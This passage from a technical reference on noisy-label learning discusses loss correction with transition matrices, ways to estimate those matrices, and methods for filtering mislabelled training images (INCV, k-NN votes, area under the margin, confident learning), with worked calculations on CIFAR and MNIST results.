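None of the established losses completely stops networks from memorising wrong labels. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) tracked test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for generalised cross-entropy and for normalised cross-entropy combined with the asymmetric unhinged loss. With both losses, accuracy rose quickly at first under five kinds of noise, including human labelling errors, but under several of them it later levelled off or fell as the networks began to fit the wrong labels. The accuracy of a network trained with a robust loss can therefore still depend on when training stops.

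Hu and Ma suspect that images of one class with different wrong labels come to share the same misleading features, so that several wrong classes gain probability together. To suppress this, they designed a loss that compares the label with every other class in turn, and combined it with one that raises the label's probability while lowering the rest. On human labels for both CIFAR datasets, the combination was more accurate than either part alone. Pair-flip noise gives each class only one wrong label, so wrong classes would be much less likely to gain probability together.

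## Correcting the loss with the flip probabilities

Unlike robust losses, loss correction trains the network using the transition matrix T, which contains the probability of each class being flipped into another. Patrini and colleagues proposed two such methods. Forward correction adjusts the network's predictions before the loss compares them with the label, while backward correction adjusts the loss instead. Forward correction outscored generalised cross-entropy by a wide margin on CIFAR-100.

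### Forward correction

Suppose there are only three classes, deer, dog and frog, and 40% of each class's labels flip to the next, with frog flipping to deer:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4&0\\0&0.6&0.4\\0.4&0&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Forward correction works in four steps:

1. The network gives the image a probability for each true class, written as a vector u.
2. Multiplying by the transposed matrix turns these into a probability for each label, $v=T^{\top}u$.
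3. The loss is −ln v for the label in the dataset.
4. At test time, the program skips the multiplication and predicts the class with the highest u.

The blurred deer from the discussion of the 50% limit is a deer with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. If the network outputs those values, step 2 gives 0.42 for "deer", 0.46 for "dog" and 0.12 for "frog". These are the frequencies of the noisy labels on such images, and cross-entropy is lowest when v matches them. The network can therefore learn the right probabilities and predict "deer", whereas without the correction it would predict "dog". Forward correction thus removes the boundary shift, which mean absolute error and generalised cross-entropy do not.

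Patrini and colleagues proved that if T is invertible, the same network minimizes both the corrected loss on noisy labels and the ordinary loss on clean ones. The proof covers cross-entropy and squared error, and assumes the network is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. They took the idea for the correction from Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014), whose *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* placed the matrix on top of the softmax as an extra layer.

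Forward correction also weakens memorisation without removing it, according to a calculation made for this reference. When the network is certain that an image is a deer, the loss is 0.51 if the label is "deer" and 0.92 if it is "dog". Memorising the wrong label, by becoming certain that this deer is a dog, would lower the loss to 0.51. With ordinary cross-entropy, memorising can lower it to zero.

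### Backward correction

Backward correction first computes the ordinary loss for every possible label and then multiplies that list by the inverse of T. For the three-class example, the inverse is

$$T^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.29&-0.86&0.57\\0.57&1.29&-0.86\\-0.86&0.57&1.29\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the network classifies a clear image of a deer with probabilities of 0.8 for deer and 0.1 for each of the other two classes. The ordinary loss is 0.22 for the label "deer" and 2.30 for either of the others. If the image is labelled "deer", the first row of the inverse gives a corrected loss of −0.37. If it is labelled "dog", the second row gives 1.11. Sixty per cent of such images are labelled "deer" and 40% "dog", so the average corrected loss is 0.6 × (−0.37) + 0.4 × 1.11 = 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss for the correct label.

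This property is stronger than the one for forward correction, because the average loss equals the clean loss for every network and not only for the best one. But it holds only on average, and each training image has just one label. In the first row, the loss for "dog" has a weight of −0.86. On an image labelled "deer", the network can therefore push the corrected loss down without limit by moving the probability of "dog" towards zero. Other images should cancel this effect, but a large network can treat each training image separately. (The argument about single images is an inference, not a published result.)

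Patrini and colleagues found forward correction more accurate than backward correction in most of their tests. They suspected that the gap came from either the numerical effects of inverting the matrix or the drastic change in the shape of the loss. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels flipped around each superclass, backward correction with the true matrix scored 53.8%, almost ten points below ordinary cross-entropy. Inverting that matrix magnifies errors by a factor of at most 1.5 (calculated here), so numerical effects are unlikely to be the cause in that case.

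### What a known matrix buys

The most striking results come from flip rates above one half. The table shows Patrini and colleagues' test accuracy when 60% of the labels in each affected class were wrong. In MNIST and CIFAR-10, labels were flipped between similar classes, which made about 30% of all labels wrong. In CIFAR-100, the flips followed the superclass cycle and made 60% of all labels wrong. Patrini and colleagues used a small fully connected network for MNIST, a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 44-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR figures are from single runs.

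| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, no added noise | 97.9% | 90.1% | 68.5% |
| Cross-entropy, noisy labels | 53.0% | 53.6% | 17.1% |
| Forward, known matrix | 97.3% | 87.6% | 68.4% |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 64.9% | 77.6% | 15.9% |
| Backward, known matrix | 93.0% | 74.3% | 36.8% |
| Backward, estimated matrix | 67.4% | 66.7% | 18.5% |

With the true matrix, forward correction recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to noise, even on CIFAR-100, where every class has more wrong labels than right ones. Above 50% noise, the labels fit a forward cycle and a backward cycle equally well, and the known matrix identifies the real one. In these experiments, the researchers gave the method the same matrix they had used to corrupt the labels, which nobody has for a real dataset. At 20% noise, there is less accuracy to recover. On CIFAR-10, forward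 correction with the true matrix scored 89.9%, against 89.0% for cross-entropy.

### When the matrix cannot be inverted

Both proofs need an invertible matrix, which means a determinant other than zero. For a full cycle over c classes,

$$\det T=(1-\varepsilon)^c-(-\varepsilon)^c$$

The determinant is zero at exactly 50% noise if c is even, but it is never zero if c is odd, because the second term then adds to the first. For example, with CIFAR-10's ten classes and 50% noise, an image that is equally likely to be an airplane, bird, deer, frog or ship gets each of the ten labels with probability 0.1. The same is true of an image that is equally likely to be an automobile, cat, dog, horse or truck, so no method could tell the two apart from their labels. Each group contains every second class around the cycle, and an odd number of classes can't be split this way.

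Even with ten classes at 50%, the loss of information affects only ambiguous images. Anyone who knows the direction of the cycle can work out that clear images with an even mixture of "dog" and "frog" labels are dogs. The 50% limit therefore applies to methods that don't know the matrix. (This and the figures below are derivations for this reference.)

When the flip probability ε is close to 50%, the matrix is invertible, but inverting it can magnify small errors by up to 1 divided by its smallest singular value. The singular values measure how much the matrix shrinks different patterns of probabilities. For a full cycle with an even number of classes, the smallest is |1−2ε|.

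| Noise | Smallest singular value | Largest magnification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% full cycle, ten classes | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 40% full cycle, ten classes | 0.20 | 5 |
| 45% full cycle, ten classes | 0.10 | 10 |
| 45% in cycles of five classes | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 50% symmetric, ten classes | 0.44 | 2.3 |

At a 45% flip rate, errors of one percentage point in the label probabilities can become errors of ten points in the class probabilities in the worst case, when the errors alternate between too high and too low around the cycle. The superclass flips on CIFAR-100 amplify errors much less because their cycles have only five classes.

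Small errors in the matrix can also change which class appears most probable, especially for ambiguous images. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives an example with five classes in which the true matrix implies probabilities of 0.30 for the fourth class and 0.25 for the third. Changing two entries, by 2% of the matrix's total, makes the third class the most probable, at 0.28 against 0.26 for the fourth.

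### Reading the matrix off confident images

When the true matrix is unknown, Patrini and colleagues estimate it from the noisy data. They first train an ordinary network on the noisy labels. For each label, they find the image to which the network gives that label with the highest probability, and they use all of the network's label probabilities for that image as one row of the matrix. If the network gives a perfectly clear image of a dog probabilities of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "frog", those numbers are the row for dogs. Researchers call such an image, which belongs to one class with certainty, an anchor point. In most experiments, they took the image at the 97th percentile of probability instead of the maximum, but this worked very poorly on CIFAR-100, so they used the maximum there.

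The rule needs an anchor point for every class and a network whose probabilities are accurate. The second requirement is harder to meet. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) points out that networks trained on noisy labels tend to be overconfident. A network that has memorised its labels may give the clearest dog image a probability of 0.99 for "dog", and the estimated matrix then shows almost no label noise.

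Above 50% noise, the rule fails even with perfect probabilities, because the label "frog" is then more common on dogs than on frogs. The image most confidently labeled "frog" is a dog, so the row for frogs contains the flip probabilities for dogs. This accounts fairly well for the estimated-matrix results at 60% noise, although Patrini and colleagues blame the CIFAR-100 result on heavy noise and few images per class. On CIFAR-10, the rule should confuse only cat and dog, the one pair that exchange labels, so an otherwise perfect network would score 80%, and forward correction scored 77.6%. On MNIST, the rule should get 5, 6 and 7 wrong and may confuse 2 with 7, so an otherwise perfect network would score 60–70%, and the measured score was 64.9%. On CIFAR-100, the rule should get every class wrong.

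### Scores below chance at 45%

The rule should work in principle when noise is below 50%, but Han and colleagues got very poor results with it at 45% full-cycle noise. The table gives the accuracy of forward correction with an estimated matrix, averaged over the last ten epochs, with ordinary training in brackets.

| Dataset | 45% full cycle | 50% symmetric | 20% symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
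| MNIST | 0.24% (56.5%) | 79.6% (66.1%) | 98.8% (94.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.61% (49.5%) | 59.8% (48.9%) | 84.6% (76.3%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.60% (32.0%) | 41.0% (25.2%) | 61.9% (47.6%) |

Random guessing would score 10% on the first two datasets and 1% on the third. A score of 0.24% on MNIST therefore means the network could tell the digits apart but gave nearly all of them the wrong label. Han and colleagues say only that the method depends heavily on a correct estimate of the matrix and fails badly when ordinary training fails.

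A likely explanation is that the estimated matrix had the partner class in place of the true class. Han and colleagues don't report which entries were wrong, so the following test is an inference.

An error in the estimated noise rate alone could not have caused this. Suppose the estimated matrix has the right partner for every class but the wrong rate. If the true rate is 45%, forward correction still puts all the probability for clear images on the true class when the estimated rate is between about 31% and 64%. Below 31%, it gives the partner some probability but still ranks the true class first.

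Getting the partners wrong is much more damaging. If the most confident image for each label comes from the preceding class, every row of the matrix shifts by one class. The corrected loss is then lowest when the network assigns every clear image to the partner of its true class. This wrong solution fits the noisy labels exactly as well as the right one, so evaluating on held-out noisy labels would not reveal the error. If this explanation is right, the network that recognises its images best should score lowest, and the MNIST score is the lowest of the three.

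The MNIST results suggest that the cause was systematic and not just a noisy estimate. Clear images of the right class have a label probability of 0.55 and those of the preceding class 0.45, so an inaccurate network could easily pick the wrong image for some classes. But it should pick the right one for others, giving intermediate accuracy. Instead, nearly every digit was wrong, and the standard deviation over five runs was only 0.03 points. Using the matrix in place of its transpose would have the same effect on every class in every run. The mistake would also go unnoticed under symmetric noise, where the matrix equals its transpose and the method worked well. This doesn't prove there was a programming error, but it is a reason not to treat the 0.24% as a property of forward correction.

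Other researchers did not see the collapse. In *Dual T* (2020), forward correction with a matrix estimated from confident images scored 94.9% on MNIST, 54.7% on CIFAR-10 and 25.1% on CIFAR-100 at 45% pair flip. These scores were 3 to 8 points higher than those of ordinary training in the same experiments. The experiments used different networks from Han and colleagues' and estimated the matrix at the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out noisy labels, which limits memorisation.

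### Better estimates

The most direct remedy is to check some labels by hand. *Meta Transition Adaptation for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a 2018 method by Hendrycks and colleagues that uses a small set of clean examples in place of the anchor points. Under pair flip at 45% noise, counting the flips in just 100 checked images per class would give the rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points (calculated here) and clearly show which class the labels flip to. Patrini and colleagues counted flips on Clothing1M, where 50,000 images have both a curated label and a noisy one. Forward correction raised accuracy there only from 68.9% to 69.8%, perhaps because human errors depend on the image as well as the class.

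If there are no checked labels, the network can learn the matrix during training. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried this but noted that infinitely many combinations of matrix and network fit the noisy labels equally well. For example, the network can learn the noise while the matrix stays at the identity, which represents no noise. They therefore started from the identity and added a penalty that pushes the matrix away from it. Han and colleagues tested a related design, the S-model, at 45% full-cycle noise. It scored 56.9% on MNIST and 48.2% on CIFAR-10, about the same as ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 it scored 21.8%, ten points below ordinary training.

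*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) chooses among the combinations by volume minimisation, which favours the matrix with the smallest determinant. If the network still confuses classes according to some matrix C, the product of the learned matrix and C is the true matrix T. The determinant of C is at most 1 in size, so the learned matrix can't have a smaller determinant than T, and it matches T when the network confuses nothing. At 45% full-cycle noise over ten classes, the determinant is about 0.002 for the true matrix and 1 for the identity. The method doesn't need a perfectly clear image of each class, but the images must be varied enough to determine the matrix. Clean labels must also dominate, because reordering the classes doesn't change the size of the determinant.

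T-revision, from *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?*, starts with the confident-image estimate and adds a correction matrix, initially zero, which it trains together with the network. It multiplies each image's loss by u/v, where u is the probability that the image's label is its true class and v is the probability that the image carries that label. At 40% noise, if the network gives an image a probability of 1 of being a deer, the weight is 1/0.6 = 1.67 if the label is "deer" and zero if it is "dog". The paper tested only symmetric noise on artificial data and left pair flip to later work.

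*Dual T* addresses overconfidence by combining the network's probabilities with a count of labels. In an invented example with 45% noise, the network gives its clearest dog image 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "frog", when the true values are 0.55 and 0.45. The method counts the labels of all the images that the network classifies as "dog" and finds 55% "dog" and 45% "frog". For the images classified as "frog", it finds 55% "frog" and 45% "horse". Combining the probabilities with these counts gives 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.50 for "dog", 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.46 for "frog" and 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.05 for "horse". These are far closer to the true values than 0.9 and 0.1, but the count is reliable only if the network hasn't memorised the labels being counted.

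*Dual T* compared the options at 45% pair flip in 2020, using a LeNet on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 90.1% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| Forward, confident images | 94.9% | 54.7% | 25.1% |
| Forward, Dual T | 97.2% | 55.8% | 26.1% |
| T-revision, confident images | 91.8% | 75.1% | 25.7% |
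| T-revision, Dual T | 96.7% | 77.7% | 26.1% |

On CIFAR-10, revising the matrix during training helps far more than starting from a better estimate, but on CIFAR-100 nothing helps much. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, and the Dual T estimate could be worse than the simple one when the training sample is small. On artificial data with two classes, the simple estimator's error, summed over the matrix, was about twice as large at 45% pair flip as at 20% symmetric noise. Dual T's error was below 0.1 in both cases.

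More recent work still relies on confident images but doesn't depend on a single one. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) averages the estimates from several. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) use label frequencies as estimates instead of the network's probabilities. For each label, they train a classifier on half the data to separate images with that label from all others. On the other half, they accept a group of the highest-scoring images and count the labels in it. They choose the cut-off that gives the largest share with that label, as long as the group contains at least one image in 200. The classifier only has to rank images well, which is easier than giving accurate probabilities. A second version trains classifiers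 with different penalties for rejecting an image and keeps the best.

Their error bound multiplies the impurity of the accepted group by 2 divided by a margin. For label j, the margin is the label's frequency on class j minus its highest frequency on any other class. At 45% pair flip, the margin is 0.55 − 0.45 and the factor is 20. At 20% symmetric noise over ten classes, the factor is about 2.6. The measured errors, which the table gives as mean absolute error per matrix entry, are also larger under pair flip. In the 45% pattern, the first class flips to the second and every other class flips to the one before it, so the pattern is not quite a full cycle.

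| Estimator | CIFAR-10, 45% flip | MNIST, 45% flip | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | MNIST, 20% symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident images | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Selection by cut-off | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Selection by penalty | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The penalty version roughly halves the error of the confident-image rule at 45%, while the cut-off version increases it. The advantage also depends on the classifier. When de Juan and colleagues used logistic regression on MNIST instead of a neural network, the confident-image rule had the lowest error of the three. Their CIFAR-10 experiments use features from a large pretrained image model, which makes the classes much easier to separate than in the older experiments.

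These errors are also relevant to the below-chance scores. Replacing a class's row with the neighbouring class's row would cause an average error of about 0.11, so the confident-image rule can't have done this for most classes here. De Juan and colleagues report no accuracy for classifiers trained with their matrices, but an error of 0.015 looks tolerable. If all of it were in the entries for the true class and its partner, the estimated flip rate would be off by 7.5 percentage points, well within the range that forward correction tolerates on clear images.

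## Finding and removing the wrong labels

Another group of methods discards the training images whose labels look wrong and trains a new network on the rest. This can greatly improve accuracy, because memorising wrong labels harms a network far more than training on fewer images. But the wrong labels are hard to find when nearly half the images in each class are mislabelled, all as the same partner class.

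### Checking labels against held-out predictions

The simplest audit splits the training set into two random halves, trains a network on the first half and uses it to predict the classes of the second. It keeps every image whose prediction agrees with its label. A second network, trained on the second half, then checks the first half in the same way. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, call this noisy cross-validation and derive how well it works when the networks have memorised their training labels, which is a bad case for the method.

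In that case, they argue, the predictions on held-out images follow the noise. An image of true class i gets the prediction j with probability $T_{ij}$, the same assumption that leads to the (1−ε) rule for test accuracy. They also assume that, within a class, errors in the prediction and errors in the label are independent. Under a full cycle, the prediction and the label are then both right with probability (1−ε)², and both name the partner class with probability ε². These are the only ways they can agree, so

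$$\text{label precision}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{label recall}=1-\varepsilon$$

Under symmetric noise over c classes, the label recall is the same, but ε² in the denominator becomes ε²/(c−1), because a wrong prediction rarely matches a wrong label by chance. The table lists values calculated for this report from both formulas with ten classes.

| Noise rate | Label recall | Label precision, full cycle | Label precision, symmetric |
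| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 45% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

For example, among 5,000 dog images with 40% full-cycle noise, 3,000 are labelled "dog" and 2,000 are labelled "frog". If the network predicts "dog" for 60% of each group and "frog" for the rest, the audit keeps 1,800 images labelled "dog" and 800 labelled "frog", so 31% of the kept labels are still wrong. It discards 1,200 correct labels and 1,200 wrong ones, so its flag precision is one half. The formulas give the same precision for a full cycle at any noise rate.

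No other pattern with the same noise rate gives a lower label precision, as Chen and colleagues' general bounds show. (Their printed upper bound has a 2 where c−1 belongs, but the formulas for the two patterns are right.)

To test the theory, they trained a ResNet-110 on half of a noisy CIFAR-10 until it converged and compared its predictions with the labels of the other half. Label precision matched the formulas closely under both noise patterns. Label recall was sometimes slightly lower, as expected of a network that also makes ordinary mistakes. They chose such a large network to make memorisation as complete as possible. A network that had learned the general pattern and memorised nothing would predict the true class of every clear image, and the same audit would be perfect at any noise rate below 50%. How well the audit works in practice depends on where the network lies between these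 two extremes.

The share of held-out images on which prediction and label agree also gives an estimate of the noise rate, but a poor one for pair flips. With full memorisation, the share at noise rate ε is (1−ε)² + ε², which is 52% at 40% noise and 50.5% at 45%, so a small error in measuring it changes the estimate a lot. The share is also 52% at 60% noise, so the estimate assumes that most labels are clean.

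### Repeating the filter

A single pass throws away many right labels. Chen and colleagues recover some of them with iterative noisy cross-validation, or INCV, which repeats the filter and trains each new network on the images it has already selected:

1. Split the candidates, which at first are the whole training set, into two random halves.
2. Train a new network on one half together with all the images selected so far, and predict the classes of the other half.
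3. Move the images whose prediction agrees with their label into the selected set, and discard those with the highest loss.
4. Exchange the halves, repeat steps 2 and 3 with a fresh network, and start the next round with the remaining candidates.

They ran four rounds on CIFAR-10, using a smaller network (ResNet-32) and training for only 50 epochs each time. This limited memorisation, and after one round both label precision and label recall were higher than the formulas predict. Further rounds raised label recall considerably and lowered label precision slightly. At 50% symmetric noise, the final selection contained about 90% of the correctly labelled images, and about 10% of the selected labels were wrong. However, images are never removed from the selected set, so a wrong label selected in the first round affects every later network.

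INCV also estimates the noise rate from the agreement in the first round, and Chen and colleagues used the formula for symmetric noise in all their experiments. Under a pair flip, this formula gives an estimate that is too low. At 52% agreement, it would give a noise rate of 29% instead of 40%. The symmetric formula for label precision would then put the share of wrong labels in the selected set at about 2% instead of 31% (calculated here for full memorisation). This share sets how many high-loss images the final training stage ignores in each batch, so it would ignore far too few.

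In that final stage, two networks train together and choose low-loss images for each other, as in co-teaching. When 40% of the labels in every CIFAR-10 class were changed to one other class, test accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 84.6% for co-teaching without the filter. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.5 points with the filter and 2.8 without it, so the filter made the results steadier, but the gain in average accuracy could be due to chance. Pleiss and colleagues got only 79.8% from INCV at 40% full-cycle noise. They trained on 45,000 images and measured accuracy after the last epoch, which may account for part of the gap.

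INCV can increase error even when the labels are right, because it discards images that are merely hard to predict. When Pleiss and colleagues tested it on the original CIFAR-100 labels, it removed 27.4% of the training set, and the error rose from 33.0% to 38.2%.

### Votes among similar images

An audit can compare an image's label with the labels of similar images instead of with a network's prediction. In *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020) train a preliminary network on the noisy data and use its class scores to find each image's k nearest neighbours. They remove an image if its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours, then train a new network on the remaining images.

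This filter performed well on CIFAR-10 under symmetric noise but did worse than competing methods when the labels followed a fixed permutation of the classes. Bahri and colleagues explain that noise with so much structure is harder to outvote. (Their program changed only half of the labels it selected for this kind of noise, so the nominal rates are twice the real ones.)

The explanation is incomplete for CIFAR-10, where Bahri and colleagues used 500 neighbours. Suppose that all the neighbours of a dog are dogs, with labels drawn independently at 45% pair flip. A vote of 11 neighbours would then pick "dog" only 63% of the time, but a vote of 500 would pick it about 99% of the time (calculated here). With 500 neighbours, the concentration of wrong labels in one class therefore does little harm by itself. The filter must fail for another reason, most likely that the preliminary network has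 begun to memorise the wrong labels, which moves dogs labelled "frog" closer to each other and to the frogs. Bahri and colleagues' theory, which covers two classes, implies that such clusters are harmful, because the vote requires more correct labels when the mislabelled points lie closer together.

Measurements by Li and colleagues support this. They scored each label by a vote of the ten nearest images, using the features of a network that had fitted its wrong labels. They evaluated the scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With 40% of the labels in each affected class flipped to a partner class, the vote's AUC was only 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 on CIFAR-100.

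On CIFAR-100, the filter did no better than most of the other methods. Bahri and colleagues suspect that distances are less informative among 100 class scores than among ten. A simpler explanation is that they again used 500 neighbours, but each class has only 500 images, so much of the vote probably came from other classes.

### The area under the margin

Pleiss and colleagues' method watches the network during training instead of testing it on held-out images. The margin of an image is the score of its label minus the highest score of any other class. If $h_k^{(t)}$ is the score for class k after epoch t and the image has label y, the area under the margin is the average over T epochs:

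$$\text{AUM}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(h_y^{(t)}-\max_{k\neq y}h_k^{(t)}\Big)$$

A wrong label usually has a negative margin until the network memorises it. Averaging over epochs matters because the margin fluctuates from one epoch to the next, and the curves for right and wrong labels cross repeatedly. When Pleiss and colleagues ranked the same images with networks of different designs, the rank correlation between networks was above 98% for the average margin, about 75% for the training loss and about 40% for the held-out loss.

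The ranking still needs a cut-off, and zero is a poor choice on CIFAR-100, where up to 40% of correctly labelled images had a negative average margin at 40% noise. The method therefore sets the cut-off using labels that are certain to be wrong. It picks N/(c+1) of the N training images at random, where c is the number of classes, and assigns them to a made-up extra class. With 45,000 images and ten classes, that is about 4,090 images. The network can predict the extra class only by memorising individual images, so their margins indicate what to expect from wrong labels. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of these margins, and the method flags every other image at or below it.

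Training stops at the first drop in the learning rate, roughly halfway through an ordinary run, to limit memorisation. A second run gives the extra label to different images, so that the method can also check the images that had it in the first run. Together the two runs take about as long as ordinary training.

### Why a pair flip breaks the cut-off

The extra class imitates symmetric noise, in which each wrong label is rare. Under a pair flip, the wrong label is common, so the network scores it much higher than the extra class. Pleiss and colleagues describe this problem, and an idealised network shows how large it is.

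Suppose the network has learned the label frequencies for clear images and memorised nothing. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so under a full cycle a right label has a margin of ln((1−ε)/ε) and a wrong label has the negative of that. An image in the extra class has a margin of −ln(c(1−ε)). The last column of the table also assumes that the margins in each group are normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of 0.4, chosen only for illustration. All values are for ten classes.

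| Noise | Right labels | Wrong labels | Extra class | Flag recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% full cycle | 1.39 | −1.39 | −2.08 | 72% |
| 30% full cycle | 0.85 | −0.85 | −1.95 | 34% |
| 40% full cycle | 0.41 | −0.41 | −1.79 | 13% |
| 40% symmetric | 2.60 | −2.60 | −1.79 | nearly 100% |

Under symmetric noise, the wrong labels lie below the extra class, so the cut-off catches them, but under a full cycle they lie above it, by a distance that grows with the noise. At 20% noise, the 99th percentile of the extra class is still high enough to catch most of them. At 40%, it misses nearly all of them, although a cut-off at zero would separate wrong labels from correct ones quite well. Choosing another percentile wouldn't help, because the 99th is already close to the top of the extra class.

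The experiments showed the same pattern. Flag precision and flag recall were both high at 20% full-cycle noise, but flag recall was poor at 30% and 40%. Two other methods, which separate right from wrong labels by fitting two overlapping distributions to the training losses, had similarly low flag recall. The next table, from Pleiss and colleagues' 2020 comparison, gives the test errors of a ResNet-32 after cleaning.

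| Dataset and noise rate | AUM, full cycle | INCV, full cycle | AUM, symmetric | INCV, symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 10.3% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 41.3% | 20.2% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 40.3% | 43.2% | 34.5% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 59.8% | 55.6% | 38.7% | 44.6% |

At 40% full-cycle noise on CIFAR-10, cleaning with the area under the margin lowered the error by only 2.4 points compared with ordinary training. By the (1−ε) rule, removing about a tenth of the wrong labels and no correct ones would have the same effect (a rough estimate, not a published figure).

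INCV is slightly behind under symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 but 21 points ahead under 40% full-cycle noise. It keeps an image when the predicted class matches the label, which amounts to a cut-off at a margin of zero. For clear images, that cut-off separates right labels from wrong ones at every noise rate below 50%. INCV also ignores high-loss images during its final training, so the filter may not explain the whole lead.

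Pleiss and colleagues suggest that extra-class images designed for this kind of noise might give a better cut-off. Imitating a pair flip would mean giving each class its own extra label and putting it on a large share of that class's images, which would then no longer help the network learn the true classes.

### Reading a precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve helps to tell a poor cut-off from a poor ranking. It plots flag precision against flag recall as the cut-off moves down a list of labels sorted from most to least suspicious. Flag recall never falls as the program flags more labels. Flag precision usually does, and it equals the overall noise rate once every label is flagged. If precision stays high until recall is nearly complete, the ranking is good, and a poor result at one point on the curve comes from the choice of cut-off.

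The table lists points on such a curve for the idealised network above, at 40% full-cycle noise and with the same invented standard deviation of 0.4. "Noise left" is the share of wrong labels among the remaining images.

| Cut-off | Flag recall | Flag precision | Right labels lost | Noise left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.86 (set by the extra class) | 13% | 99% | 0.1% | 37% |
| −0.41 | 50% | 94% | 2% | 25% |
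| 0 | 84% | 78% | 16% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 64% | 35% | 5% |

With the cut-off set by the extra class, almost every flagged label is wrong, but removing the flagged labels leaves the dataset nearly as noisy as before. Moving the cut-off to zero removes most of the wrong labels but also a sixth of the correct ones. Someone who plans to check the flagged labels by hand may prefer high precision, since every false alarm takes time to review. For automatic removal, the choice depends on how many correct labels the training set can lose. CIFAR-10 has thousands of correct labels per class, while CIFAR-100 at 40% noise has only about 300.

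Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) judge rankings this way in *Learning from Training Dynamics*. One of their measures is average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. It is calculated by multiplying the precision at each cut-off by the gain in recall since the previous cut-off, then adding up the results. Random flagging has an average precision of about the noise rate, so scores at 20% and 40% noise aren't directly comparable. They also measure the precision at the cut-off where recall reaches 95%. In the invented example, that precision is 64%.

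Their own method learns the ranking from examples. They add artificial noise to a dataset with nearly clean labels, train an ordinary classifier on it, and record the probability the classifier gives each image's label at every epoch. They then train a small recurrent network to tell wrong labels from right ones by reading these probabilities in order, and the trained network can judge other datasets. It ranked labels better than the area under the margin did, both under asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and when the wrong labels stayed within a CIFAR-100 superclass. This comparison covers only the rankings, because it left out the extra class. Reading only the label's own probability is a handicap under a heavy pair flip, because a classifier that hasn't memorised its labels gives right and wrong ones similar probabilities.

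### Confident learning

Confident learning, a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, uses the class probabilities from held-out predictions as well as the predicted class. It sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class on the images labelled with it. An image labelled "frog" counts as a likely dog if its probability for "dog" reaches the dog threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, the image is counted under the most probable one. The method uses these counts to estimate how many images have each combination of true class and label, and then uses the estimates to flag suspected label errors.

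Unlike the extra class, the thresholds adjust to a pair flip. Suppose again that the network has learned the label frequencies at a 40% full cycle. Of the images labelled "frog", 60% are frogs, to which the network gives a "frog" probability of 0.6, and 40% are dogs, to which it gives 0.4. The threshold for "frog" is the average of these probabilities over the images, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the threshold for "dog" is the same. A dog labelled "frog" has a probability of 0.6 for "dog", which is above the threshold, and 0.4 for "frog", which is below it, so the method identifies the image as a dog.

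But little room is left for error. If the network's probability for "dog" is too low by more than 0.08, the image no longer passes. At 45% noise, the threshold is 0.505 and the room shrinks to 0.045. At 40% symmetric noise over ten classes, it is 0.22. (These values are calculated here.)

If the held-out networks have memorised their own labels, most of their predictions are nearly certain, so the thresholds no longer matter. The method then flags an image whenever the predicted class differs from the label, which is the simple audit that Chen and colleagues analysed. With full-cycle noise at a rate of 40%, it would flag 48% of the labels, with a flag precision of 0.5 and a flag recall of 0.6.

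### The label-swap audit

Li and colleagues' label-swap audit, published in November 2026, is designed for networks that have already memorised their wrong labels. It needs only the trained network and its labelled training images. The audit uses gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to lower the loss on one image:

1. For each image, compute the gradient for certain weights in the last four blocks of the network. Take absolute values and divide them by their sum. The result, which Li and colleagues call the gradient allocation, records which weights the image would change most.
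2. Average the allocations of all the images that carry the same label, to get a profile of each label.
3. Find the other label whose profile most resembles the image's allocation.
4. Compute the allocation again as if the image had that other label, and flag the image if the new allocation fits the new label better than the old allocation fitted the old one.

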